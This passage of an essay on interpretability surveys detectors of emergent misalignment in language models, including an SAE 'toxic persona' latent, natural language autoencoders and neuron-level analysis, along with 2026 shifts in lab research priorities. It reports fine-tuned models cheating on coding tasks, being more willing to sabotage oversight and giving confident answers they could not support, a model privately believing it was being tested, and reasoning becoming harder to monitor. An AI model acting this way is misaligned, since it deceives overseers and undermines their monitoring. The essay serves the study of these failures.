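Someone could also read the training data. If 5% of a dataset is bad, a random sample of 100 examples will contain about five bad ones, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For obviously bad advice, this takes less work than training an SAE. Reading the data works less well if the errors are too subtle for the reader to recognize, or if the model learns from rewards and there are no example answers to read. A monitor of the model's internals would be most useful in these situations.

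It is also unclear whether the signal at 5% was an early warning or a false alarm. The copy trained on that mixture did not become measurably misaligned, and misalignment appeared only in copies trained on more bad data. A better test would follow individual training runs and check whether latent #10 rises before misalignment does and stays low in runs that stay aligned.

The experiment on cheating in coding tasks is closer to what a developer would want, because latent #10 pointed to a real problem that the main misalignment test missed. GPT-4o scored zero on that test after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, yet the latent was more active than in a copy trained on honest solutions. In further tests, the cheating copy was more willing to sabotage oversight and to give confident answers to questions that required tools it could not access. The latent's rise was smaller than in the broadly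 misaligned copies, so a developer who set the alarm threshold using those copies might have overlooked it.

Detectors can also miss misalignment. Latent #10 was hardly active in the copies that gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on human-written data, so developers would need another way to find such problems.

### Research priorities in 2026

Google DeepMind's team moved further away from SAEs after its negative results. In December 2025, it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

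Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its long-term aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

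One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This also affects research on personas, because some of the best evidence for misaligned characters came from o3-mini's chains of thought, and those of newer models may reveal less.

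The same trend makes detectors that look inside the model more valuable, but they need not be SAEs. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, although the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of doing this. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The method helped to show that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Subhash Kantamneni also led the study of 113 datasets, and Dan Mossing, another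 member of the team, co-wrote Wang and colleagues' paper.

Such descriptions could be a useful check on the label "toxic persona", because they are not limited to a fixed dictionary and can distinguish a cruel character from a cruel joke. But as with SAEs, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description of a villain would need the same tests as a label for a latent.

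Work on SAEs continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a June project on "turn-averaged" SAEs. If, as the name suggests, these learn from activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, they could suit persona research well, since a character's traits usually show over many sentences and rarely in a single token.

Other researchers question whether dictionaries are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can study neurons directly. SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but warns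 that some reactions were exaggerated and that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons is not based on comparable figures. If Cammarata is right, researchers could look for personas in a model's own neurons, which would avoid reconstruction error and the risk that a second dictionary would divide things differently. A character might still be spread over thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear function.
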